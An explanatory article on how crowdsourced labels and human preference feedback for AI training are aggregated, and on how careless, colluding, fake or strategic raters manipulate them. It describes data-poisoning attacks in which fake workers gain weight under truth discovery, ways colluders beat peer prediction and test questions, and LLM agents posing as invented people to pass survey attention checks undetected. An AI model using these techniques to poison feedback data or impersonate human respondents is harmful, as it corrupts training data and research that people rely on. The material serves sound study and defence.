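A majority vote gives careful and careless workers the same influence. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each worker's error rates from the answers alone. It can start from the majority answers and count how often each worker departs from them. It then works out the most likely answers again, giving reliable workers more weight, and repeats both steps until the results settle. For a choice between two answers, a worker who is right with probability *a* on either kind of question gets the weight

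$$\log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

A worker who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, enough to outvote five workers who are right 60% of the time and have a weight of 0.41 each. Someone who clicks at random has a weight of 0. A lone saboteur who reverses every label has a negative weight, so the method counts each of their votes as a vote for the opposite label.

The Dawid-Skene method assumes that workers make mistakes independently. Suppose five honest workers each choose the right answer 70% of the time, and four colluders always choose the wrong one. The colluders win the majority vote whenever at least one honest worker makes a mistake, which happens on 83% of questions. Judged against that vote, each colluder seems to be right 83% of the time and each honest worker only 47%. The method then gives the colluders more weight, so in the next round the four of them outvote the five honest workers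 on every question.

### How colluders earn extra weight

For ratings on a scale, requesters can use truth discovery, a family of methods that trust workers more the closer they are to the consensus. One of these, conflict resolution on heterogeneous data (CRH), starts with the plain average rating for each item. It adds up the squared gaps between worker *u*'s ratings and these averages to get a total *D_u*, and gives the worker the weight

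$$w_u=\log\frac{\sum_k D_k}{D_u}$$

It then recalculates the averages with these weights, and repeats.

Suppose three careful workers rate ten chatbot answers from 0 to 10. On the first nine answers, each worker is two points above the consensus on three, two points below it on three, and exactly at it on the other three. All three give the tenth answer an 8. The table shows the combined rating for the tenth answer when other workers join them. The careless worker is five points off on every answer, in no consistent direction. The colluders give the consensus rating on the first nine answers. All the newcomers give the tenth answer a 3.

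| Who joins the three careful workers | Plain average | CRH | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careless worker | 6.75 | 7.8 | 8 |
| Two colluders | 6.0 | 4.5 | 8 |

CRH handles the careless worker well, giving them about a ninth of a careful worker's weight. But it gives each colluder more than three times a careful worker's weight, which makes the result worse than the plain average. Colluders can confer before they answer and so get closer to the consensus than honest workers, whose answers scatter around it. The median does not depend on workers' records and stays at 8, though a third colluder would move it to 5.5.

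Truth discovery, like the vote filters proposed for Chatbot Arena, penalises honest people with unusual tastes. It will also be slow to follow a change in tastes, because the first workers with the new tastes will look unreliable.

### Four fake workers and sixty documents

In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) tested such an attack on real ratings. In one dataset, 38 workers had rated how strongly 700 documents expressed an emotion, on a scale from −100 to 100, with ten workers rating each document. The attacker added fake workers and tried to move the combined ratings of 60 chosen documents as far as possible. When 10% of the workers were fake, the average error under CRH was 93.69.

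That figure is easy to misread because it is an average of squared distances. Its square root is about 9.7 points, or 5% of the scale. The figure also measures how far the attack moved the ratings from CRH's estimates before the attack, which may not have been correct.

The attack was still efficient. Under the paper's rule for adding fake workers, 10% means four accounts, with one false rating beside the ten honest ones on each chosen document. A single rating would have to be about 106 points from the honest average to move a plain average of eleven ratings by 9.7 points. The fake workers also had to stay within the range of the honest ratings for each document, so the weight they gained probably accounts for much of the effect.

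The fake workers gained weight by giving up some of their targets. Where a false rating could achieve little, they agreed with the honest workers, which gave their ratings more weight on the remaining documents. In a test with 20% fake workers, they ended up with higher weights than the honest workers. The CRH formula may have helped, because it adds up a worker's squared gaps instead of averaging them. The four fake accounts shared sixty documents, or about fifteen each, while the honest workers had rated 184 each on average, so even a fairly inaccurate fake worker could have a smaller total and so a higher weight.

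The strongest version of the attack assumes the attacker knows the method and every honest rating. The attack did less damage when the attacker knew only some of the ratings. Fake workers who rated at random, or who always gave the highest rating any honest worker had given, were also less effective.

Fang and colleagues propose two defences. The first, median of weighted averages, sorts a document's ratings from lowest to highest, divides them into groups, takes a weighted average of each group and uses the median of those averages. With four groups, as in this dataset, the median is the midpoint of the middle two averages, so the highest and lowest ratings have no direct influence. However, a false rating that is only moderately wrong can still fall in a middle group.

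The second defence, maximise influence of estimation, measures how much the combined ratings would change without each worker and removes the workers with the largest effect. It reduced the error more than the first defence did, but it requires knowing that an attack is under way and how many workers are fake. As with Trim-*K*, overestimating that number discards honest data.

Both defences reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. On a dataset of temperature forecasts with 30% fake workers, the first defence left a squared error of 14.57, which corresponds to an error of about 3.8 degrees. Fang and colleagues designed the false ratings to beat the undefended methods, so an attacker who planned for the defences might do more damage.

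### Questions with known answers

Requesters can also check workers directly by mixing in test questions whose answers they know. Suppose a requester includes ten test comparisons and keeps workers who get at least eight right. A careful worker who is right 90% of the time passes 93% of the time, and someone who clicks at random passes 5% of the time.

A strategic worker passes the test questions as often as a careful one. If the worker wants to spoil only the comparisons about one medicine, and these make up 2% of the questions, there is an 82% chance that none of ten randomly chosen test questions will be about that medicine. Even if one is, the worker can get it wrong and still pass.

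Workers are especially hard to test on preference questions because many of these questions have no correct answer. The requester has to use pairs in which one answer is obviously better, and workers may recognise these as tests. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) adds that test questions can fail when participants collude, as students might when they grade each other's work.

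Attention checks are a simpler kind of test, such as an instruction to choose "disagree" on a certain line. The review *Imposters, Bots, and Other Threats to Data Integrity in Online Research* concludes that they catch careless people and some bots but are ineffective against fraudulent participants.

### A small sample the requester can trust

Steinhardt and colleagues show that a requester can get good results even when most workers are dishonest, by personally rating a few items after the workers have finished. This holds even if the dishonest workers collude and know exactly how the honest ones behave.

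If only 200 of 1,000 workers are honest, the other 800 could form four blocs of 200, each as consistent as the honest workers but with the good and bad items mixed up. The requester cannot tell from the ratings alone which of the five blocs is honest. But there can be at most five separate blocs of that size, so the requester only has to choose among them. If a false bloc agrees with the requester on half of all comparisons by chance, it will match all of ten trusted judgements about once in a thousand times, and the risk that any of the four does so is about 0.4%. With a million workers and the same honest share, there could still be at most five blocs, so the requester would need no more judgements.

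The formal result concerns a requester who wants to find the best share β of the items. If a share α of the workers is reliable and the requester accepts a loss of ε in average quality, the number of ratings the requester must make grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\varepsilon)}{\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

The number of ratings each worker must make grows in proportion to 1/(βα³ε⁴). If a fifth of workers are reliable (α = 0.2), half the items are to be kept (β = 0.5) and the acceptable loss is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 (ε = 0.1), that expression equals 2.5 million, before multiplying by an unstated constant. Steinhardt and colleagues think the number required of workers could probably be lower. The theorem is good evidence that a small trusted sample can be enough in principle, but it can't be used to decide how many ratings to buy.

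*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) extends the idea to other kinds of learning. When at least half the data may be false, its method, called list-decodable learning, produces a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. The number of verified data points needed to choose from a list of *m* answers grows only with log *m*. The developer with ten ratings lacked this kind of outside information.

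Even the best answer on the list may be rough. If a share α of the data is real and has spread at most σ, the error in an estimated average can be around σ/√α, ignoring constants and logarithms, or about 3σ if a tenth of the data is real. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that such errors carry over to the final choice, however well the trusted data identify the best candidate.

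Requesters also need to choose trusted items carefully. Two blocs that disagree only about one medicine would look almost the same on a random sample, so the requester should judge some of the pairs on which they disagree. Steinhardt and colleagues count as reliable only those workers who roughly agree with the requester about which items are better, so a requester with unusual tastes could reject the honest majority. If tastes change, an old trusted sample could also lead a requester to reject workers who represent current users. The trusted judgements need to be recent and to come from the people the system will serve.

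### Paying workers for informative agreement

Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, is meant to make honest work pay when the requester has no correct answers. Paying two workers whenever they agree would not be enough, because both could always choose the answer on the left. In a later version, a worker gains a point for matching a partner's answer to the same question and loses a point for matching the partner's answer to a different question.

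Suppose the better answer is equally often on the left and on the right, and careful workers find it 80% of the time. Two careful workers agree 68% of the time on the same question and match 50% of the time on different questions, so they earn the difference, 0.18 points on average. Workers who always choose the left-hand answer match every time in both cases and earn nothing, and workers who click at random also earn nothing on average.

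Colluders can beat the rule with a shared shortcut whose result varies from question to question, such as choosing the longer answer. If length is unrelated to quality, two colluders always agree on the same question but match on different questions only half the time, so they earn 0.5 points. They earn nothing when paired with careful workers, but colluding still earns more than working carefully once colluders make up more than about 26% of the possible partners. One person with several accounts can act as both colluders, and Douceur showed that only a trusted authority can rule such accounts out.

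Workers can easily copy answers from a chatbot, which makes them agree without communicating. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose that requesters collect a chatbot's answers themselves and compare workers only across questions on which the chatbot gave the same answer. Workers who copied that chatbot then match on both questions and earn nothing. Careful workers still earn something because their answers contain information that the chatbot's do not. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent of theirs, their average earnings fall from 0.18 to about 0.12.

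The correction works best if the requester uses the same chatbot as the workers. In tests on two sets of subjective labels, Zhang and colleagues found that repeated answers from one model usually remained slightly correlated after the correction, but less so than human answers. They conclude that the method can detect workers who copy answers or click at random on some questions. It may fail against someone who does the work first and then decides when to misreport. Payment also does little to deter a saboteur who cares more about the result than the fee.

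### Language models as survey respondents

For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answers surveys as an invented person with an age, an education and a political party. Across 6,000 trials of 20 attention checks, it made ten errors, a pass rate of 99.8%. Some surveys try to expose AI with tasks that few people can do, such as writing code in an old programming language. The agent declined 97.7% of these tasks. Using the agent to complete a survey cost about $0.05, while a typical survey pays $1.50.

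Even small models can pass attention checks. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, all running on a single computer. The agents passed the text and image checks in all 600 runs of a survey the researchers had built.

Westwood also calculated how many fake respondents could have changed the leader in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. The polls had 1,599 respondents on average, and between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough. The race was very close, so the leader was easy to change, as it is on a leaderboard with nearly tied models.

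A fake worker must do more than pass these checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that an agent on a well-run platform would also need a credible account history and would have to avoid detection across many surveys, which Westwood did not test. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their point is sound. To save time, Westwood generated most of the answers without having the agent enter them on a survey site. However, an attacker may be able to buy an account history. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that people buy and sell MTurk worker numbers on Facebook.

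Some newer checks are harder for AI agents to pass. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study by Çelebi and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video-based check, compared with 17% of AI agents. This gap may not last, because models improve quickly.

Estimates of how often AI answers surveys differ widely, partly because researchers count different things. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, that looked for responses produced with no human involved. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, but about 16% of 400 from MTurk. Westwood objected that outsiders cannot verify the result because Prolific has not given them access to its detector.

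People who get help from a chatbot are more common. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) checked written answers from the summer of 2025 for signs of AI use. They suspected it in 8% of about 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of about 50 on MTurk. About two-fifths of the MTurk group had closely related network addresses, which may mean that some people used several accounts. When they asked another 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they found no sign of it.

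The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 tasks. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions, with no detectable increase over more than three years. This figure could be too high for Prolific as a whole because all of these workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, or too low because most also used other AI services, which the study did not cover.

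The rate in a particular dataset can be much higher than the 1% average, because 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. More than half of the assisted submissions included help with attitudes, preferences or other personal judgements. About half included help with choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, which Prolific's detector misses because it covers only open-ended questions. Requesters approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, almost the same share as for the rest.

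Workers who copy preference ratings from the same chatbot can act as a bloc even if none of them intends to mislead. On topics where the chatbot's preferences differ from people's, truth discovery can give their shared errors more weight, just as it did with the colluders' ratings. Sehgal and colleagues recommend vetting workers on their record across many studies. Excluding the 21 workers with the most assisted submissions would have reduced the overall rate of such submissions from 1% to 0.4%. Such vetting would catch habitual copying, but a colluder who lies on only a few questions would still have a good record.

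## Raters who exaggerate to get their way

Many raters only want a system to suit them, not to break it or plant a falsehood in it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara share a chatbot with one setting for how much it explains, from 0 (just the answer) to 1 (as much as possible). Ana wants 0.4, Ben wants 0.5 and Cara wants 0.6, and each is less happy the further the setting is from what they want.

A developer who wants to protect the worst-served person picks the midpoint between the lowest and highest requests, which is 0.5. If Cara asks for 0.8 instead of the 0.6 she wants, the midpoint moves to 0.6, while the median stays at 0.5. But if she asks honestly and also opens two fake accounts that repeat her request, three of the five requests are for 0.6, so the median moves to 0.6.

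| Requests | Midpoint of the extremes | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 (honest) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 (Cara exaggerates) | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 (Cara adds two accounts) | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.6 |

The duplicates don't move the midpoint, because copying a request doesn't make it more extreme, but a rater can still move it in their favor by exaggerating. Duplicates can move the median, but exaggeration can't, and either can move the mean.

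If Cara's taste really changes to 0.8, the midpoint is arguably the better rule. It leaves her and Ana each 0.2 away from what they want, whereas the median leaves Cara 0.3 away. The developer receives the same 0.8 whether Cara has changed her mind or is exaggerating.

Ana can exaggerate too. If Cara asks for 0.8, Ana can ask for 0 and bring the midpoint down to 0.4. Cara then asks for 1, and neither can do better, so the midpoint is back at 0.5. It returns to 0.5 only because their wishes lie around the middle of the scale. If the three had wanted 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the midpoint would have ended at 0.6 instead of 0.7, because Cara would have reached the top of the scale while Ana could still ask for less.

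### Why a lone rater can't exploit the median

Cara's wish is above the median of 0.5. If she asks for more, the median stays the same. If she asks for less than 0.5, the median moves further from what she wants. The same reasoning applies in reverse to Ana, whose wish is below the median, and Ben already has what he wants. With an odd number of people, the median is therefore strategyproof.

The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 which other rules are strategyproof. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, 2026) summarises his result, which covers rules that use only each person's ideal setting, treat everyone alike, and never choose a setting when another would suit somebody better and nobody worse. Among these, the strategyproof rules are the ones that add some fixed, made-up requests to the real ones and take the median of all of them. Adding 0 and 1 to the three honest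 requests leaves the median at 0.5. Adding 0 twice gives 0.4, the lowest real request, so "always choose the lowest request" is also strategyproof.

An even number of people causes a small problem if the rule takes the point halfway between the two middle requests, because someone can then gain by exaggerating. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two people who want 0 and 1 on a scale without limits. Honest requests produce 0.5, but the person who wants 0 can get it by asking for −1. Adding one made-up request, fixed in advance, makes the number of requests odd and removes the incentive to exaggerate.

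### Exaggerating through comparisons

Raters can still exaggerate when they compare answers instead of naming a setting. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe each answer by a list of features, such as how brief or warm it is. A rater's score for the answer is a weighted sum of those features, and different raters have different weights.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a stronger preference produces more consistent labels. A rater with a mild preference can therefore appear to have a strong one by picking the same kind of answer almost every time.

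Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof, using one small example for each. Answer A scores 0.5 for both brevity and warmth, while answer B scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for warmth.

One of the methods, pessimistic social welfare, picks the answer with the highest total score across raters, using cautious estimates of their weights. With enough data, the caution makes no difference. Suppose Dana cares only about brevity and Eli only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. Answer A is worth 0.5 to each of them, and answer B is worth 0.75 to Dana and nothing to Eli, so the method picks A. If Dana labels pairs as though she disliked warmth as much as she likes brevity, A's total falls from 1 to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, and the method picks B, which Dana prefers.

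The other method comes from *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), which takes the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences. The method trains the model to maximise the score of whichever group it serves worst. Suppose Eli now gives brevity and warmth a weight of 0.5 each. Answer A is worth 0.5 to both raters, while B is worth 0.75 to Dana and 0.375 to Eli, so the method picks A. If Dana again pretends to dislike warmth, A appears worth nothing to her. The worst-served rater now seems better off with B, so the method picks B.

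Dana wins here by appearing to be the person the model serves worst. She would gain less if the model could vary its answers at random. The method would then give B four-sevenths of the time, and her score would rise from 0.5 to 0.64 instead of 0.75, so she would still have a reason to lie.

### Damage through a feature nobody cares about

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can destroy nearly all the benefit that the other raters would otherwise have received under pessimistic social welfare.

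A version of their example has eleven raters. Ten of them give accuracy a weight of 1. The eleventh gives mentions of a certain brand a weight of 1, and nobody cares how many semicolons an answer contains. The method allows weights of up to 10. One available answer scores 9.9 for accuracy and 0 for everything else. The other scores 0 for accuracy, 0.1 for brand mentions and 10 for semicolons.

If everybody is honest, the accurate answer wins by 99 to 0.1. But the eleventh rater can label pairs as though only semicolons mattered, with a weight of 10. The answer full of semicolons then has an apparent total of 100 and wins. The true total falls from 99 to 0.1, while the rater who lied gains 0.1. Lying has no downside for that rater, because they don't care about semicolons either way.

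This depends on the honest raters having mild preferences compared with the strongest preference the method accepts. If the ten had valued accuracy with a weight of 2, the accurate answer would have totaled 198, and no single rater could have overturned it. A developer can get similar protection by limiting the weight of any one rater. With a limit of 5, the answer full of semicolons could reach only 50. The limit would also reduce the influence of a rater who really cares that much.

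### What strategyproofness costs

Other methods share this difficulty. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that if a voting rule has at least three possible winners and no single voter always decides the result, somebody can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. The theorem doesn't apply to Moulin's medians because it assumes that voters may rank the options in any order. On a scale of explanation length, nobody who wants 0.4 would prefer 0.6 to 0.5.

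Ordinary preference training is open to this kind of manipulation. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) points out that learning one scoring function from many raters resembles the Borda count, a voting rule in which a ballot ranking four options gives them 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Suppose three raters rank four answers in the order B, A, C, D, and two rank them A, B, C, D. B beats A by 13 points to 12. If one of the two who prefer A dishonestly puts B last, B drops to 11 points and A wins with 12.

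Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, measure a lie by how many extra honest copies of the same voter would achieve as much. In the example it takes two. With *m* options, a lie under the Borda count is worth at most *m* − 2 honest votes, however many people vote. Under instant runoff, which eliminates the least popular option in each round, a lie can be worth as many honest votes as there are other voters. Berker and colleagues also prove that if a rule treats voters alike and lets any option win, it cannot guarantee a limit below *m* − 2 for electorates of every size. A limit of *m* − 2 is useful in an election with four candidates, but a chatbot has so many possible answers that the limit offers little protection.

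Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with *k* raters, any strategyproof training method has a worst case in which the model achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average score. Their proof turns an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes an answer with its own feature, and each rater gives a weight of 1 to their favourite, slightly less to their second choice and almost nothing to the rest. If a training method were strategyproof, the voting rule built from it would be too. By the theorem, the method must then either follow one particular rater's preferences or choose between two fixed answers. The same limit applies to methods that choose at random because, by an extension of the theorem, they can only mix these two kinds of rule.

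Suppose ten raters each have a favourite answer that nobody else likes, but all score the same second choice at 0.99. A method that follows one rater's favourite gets a total score of about 1, while the shared second choice would have scored 9.9. More data wouldn't help, because even with perfect information about everyone's preferences, the method couldn't choose the compromise without giving raters a reason to exaggerate. Real raters' preferences usually overlap more than this, so the average loss could be much smaller than the theorem's worst case.

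### A median for each feature

To avoid this trade-off, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model can adjust each feature independently. (In their terms, the average feature values that models can achieve form a hyperrectangle, a box in many dimensions.) The election in their proof violates this assumption, because an answer with more of one feature has less of another.

If each feature can be adjusted independently, the best model for a given set of weights maximizes the features with positive weights and minimizes those with negative ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues take the median of the raters' weights for each feature, which in effect decides each feature's direction by majority vote. A rater who wants more warmth already gets it if the median weight for warmth is positive, and if the median is negative, it stays negative whatever positive number they report. So if the developer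 knew the reported weights exactly, no rater could do better than to report honestly.

In practice the developer has to estimate the weights from labels. The algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has three steps:

1. For each rater, find the weights that make their labels most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE) and a region of plausible weights around them.
2. Collect every feature-by-feature median that could result from taking one plausible set of weights per rater.
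3. Choose the model whose score is highest under the least favourable of those medians.

Estimation errors can change the sign of a median, which gives raters a small reason to misreport. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, rater *i* can gain no more than

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons per rater and *C* is a constant. The quantity κ_i is larger if the rater's comparisons reveal little about some of the ways the finished model could behave. Quadrupling *n* halves the limit. The comparisons have to cover all the model's possible behaviours, not just good ones, because a false report could push the model towards any of them.

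A further theorem limits how far the model's average score falls short of the best possible one. The shortfall is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}+C\,k\,\kappa^\star\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best model's behaviour. Having more raters reduces the first term but increases the second. With ten times as many raters, each would have to label about a hundred times as many pairs to keep the second term the same, which makes a thousand times as many labels in all. This is only an upper limit, so the real need may be smaller.

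The same limit holds if raters exaggerate, provided that they follow a strategy that is never worse for them than any other. Under this algorithm, raters who follow such a strategy can overstate how much they like or dislike a feature, but they can't reverse the sign of that preference. Overstatement may help slightly by making the sign easier to estimate.

However, the proof of the first term relies on the median of the raters' weights getting close to their mean as more raters join. This happens if the weights are spread symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose 60% of raters mildly dislike a feature, with a weight of −1, and 40% like it a lot, with a weight of 3. The mean is 0.6, so more of the feature would raise the average score, but the median is −1, so the algorithm gives raters less of the feature. Adding more raters in the same proportions doesn't change this.

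The assumption that features are independent matters just as much. Suppose the model can give only the two answers from the earlier example, A (brevity 0.5, warmth 0.5) and B (brevity 0.75, warmth 0), and takes the median weight for each feature.

| Rater | Weight on brevity | Weight on warmth | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1 | 0.4 | B |
| Eli | 0.5 | 0.6 | A |
| Finn | 2 | 1.2 | A |
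| Median, all honest | 1 | 0.6 | A |
| Median if Dana claims 2 for brevity | 2 | 0.6 | B |

Dana gets her way against the other two by exaggerating in a direction she honestly favours. The median stops her from reversing the sign of a weight, but here the size of the weight matters too, because more brevity means less warmth. Real answers often have this kind of conflict. For example, a chatbot can't fully explain the chemistry of egg white in five words.

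### Pulling in a false direction

Another way to extend the median to several features is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's ideal point. With a single feature, it equals the ordinary median. Machine-learning researchers often use it to combine contributions from people they don't trust, because no minority of colluders can move it wherever they like. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues stress that it is not strategyproof.

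To see why, suppose each person pulls on the result with equal force toward the point they report. The result comes to rest where the pulls cancel out. With three people, this happens when the pulls are 120 degrees apart. If one person's ideal point is so far to the right that their pull is always horizontal, the result can lie only on a line through a second person's ideal point, at a fixed angle. The third person, who is strategic, can slide the result along this line by changing their report.

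If the strategic person is honest, the result stops where the line makes a 60-degree angle with the direction of their ideal point. The point on the line nearest their ideal is further along. By reporting a false point, they can move the result there and cut its distance from their ideal by about 13%.

With more people, the gain can be much larger. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no single limit on the factor gained covers every case. The worst cases occur when the other people's ideal points lie almost along one line, as they might in a polarised dispute. The result is then easier to move in some directions than in others, so pulling straight towards one's goal is not the most effective strategy. The best false report lies closer to the line of dispute than the person's true opinion does. If everyone reports this way, the reports become more polarised than the true opinions, which strengthens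 the incentive further.

These cases arise only when the strategic person's ideal point is in a very particular place. For a large population whose ideal points follow a reasonably smooth distribution in at least five dimensions, El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that the gain from exaggerating has a limit, which depends on the distribution. Stretching or compressing some dimensions before taking the geometric median can lower this limit.

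Taking the median of each coordinate separately gives people no reason to exaggerate if they care only about their straight-line distance from the result. Jia proves that no other strategyproof rule that treats people alike has a better worst-case total distance. The total is never more than about 1.55 times the smallest possible, however many people or dimensions there are. But in Jia's setting the result can be any point in space, and a developer choosing among real answers doesn't have that freedom, as Dana's manipulation showed.

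### Counting directions instead of strengths

Raters would gain nothing by exaggerating if the developer ignored how strong their preferences are. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling each question the model will face by a vote on which of two answers is better. The model may give the majority's answer, or it may give each answer in proportion to its votes. As long as an extra vote for an answer never makes the model less likely to give it, no rater can do better than to vote honestly on every question.

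One rule of this kind is random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random for each question and follows their choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match the average effect on each rater, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for every rater.

People with strong preferences lose out. If most raters slightly prefer one answer and a few are badly harmed by it, a vote on direction usually favours the majority. In the worst case, random dictatorship loses almost all of the achievable benefit. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the loss was limited for real preferences about kidney allocation, food distribution, chatbot answers and trolley problems. Even so, in the data on chatbot answers, some raters did worse than they would have with a model that chose at random.

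Ordinary RLHF can also become strategyproof in this model. If every rater always picks the answer they prefer, pooling everyone's labels gives the same average result as counting votes on each question. These raters can't make their preferences look stronger, because their labels are already perfectly consistent. The proof also requires the training questions to match those the trained model will face, so a natural shift in prompts would remove the guarantee.

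### Paying for honest reports

Economists often deal with exaggeration by making people pay for their influence. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) applies this idea to a company that trains one model for several clients, each of whom reports what they want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) places the approach in the tradition of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, under which each participant pays for the loss their report causes the others.

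Under the VCG rule, Dana would have had no reason to lie in the example of pessimistic social welfare. Her false report raised her own score by 0.25 but lowered Eli's by 0.5. If she had to pay that 0.5, she would end up with 0.25, instead of the 0.5 she would get by reporting honestly and paying nothing.

The calculation requires scores that can be converted into money and participants who are willing to pay. Companies commissioning a model might agree to pay, but people pressing a thumbs-up button probably wouldn't. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, so their own method doesn't use them.

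Developers can also pay raters for accuracy, which works well if somebody else determines the right answer. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) shows what happens if a rater can influence it. Suppose a rater estimates the probability that an answer will count as good, and a standard scoring rule pays more the closer the estimate is to the final verdict. The honest estimate is 50%. If reporting 60% also makes a favourable verdict 60% likely, the rater's average payment rises by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. More generally, moving the verdict's probability by ε raises the payment by ε². The same could happen if a developer pays raters for agreeing with a reward model trained on those raters' labels. Peer prediction avoids relying on a single verdict but still fails if enough raters collude.

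A system can reward raters with influence instead of money. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and giving more weight to users who tend to prefer the stronger model's answers. This should reduce the influence of careless users, but not that of a strategic user who exaggerates on only one topic.

### Would real raters bother?

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, call strategyproofness "a less pressing concern" for preference training than for elections. They argue that there are very many possible answers and that training scores each one instead of picking a single winner. They also suggest that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases may be more common problems than strategic raters.

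The argument from the number of answers is weak if the method learns general features. The rater who pretended to love semicolons didn't need to know which answers the model might give, because the reward model would apply the false preference to all of them. The argument from what raters are like is stronger. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) report in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers have recruited raters through services such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI, and ask them to apply set criteria, such as which answer is more helpful. Many of these raters may never use the finished model.

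Some raters may not have settled preferences to exaggerate. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters from its data reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. But this kind of filter doesn't protect against strategic raters, who tend to be unusually consistent, and it would increase their influence by removing other raters.

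Raters may also lack the knowledge to lie successfully. Berker and colleagues note that working out the best dishonest vote is computationally hard under many voting rules, and that a voter who misjudges what others will do can end up worse off. Simple exaggeration takes less knowledge. In the example with Ana and Ben, Cara does better by asking for anything between 0.6 and 1 than by being honest. She only needs to know that she wants more explanation than the others do and that the developer protects the worst-served person.

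How much a rater has at stake depends on why the developer asked them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who apply the developer's own standards, raters who provide evidence about some fact, and raters with the authority to decide on behalf of the public. A contractor checking answers against a rulebook has little to gain from exaggerating. Members of the public whose preferences will shape a system they use have much more to gain, and the developer most owes them an explanation of how their votes count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that raters become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, so a developer who explains the rule should first choose one that gives raters little to gain from exaggerating.
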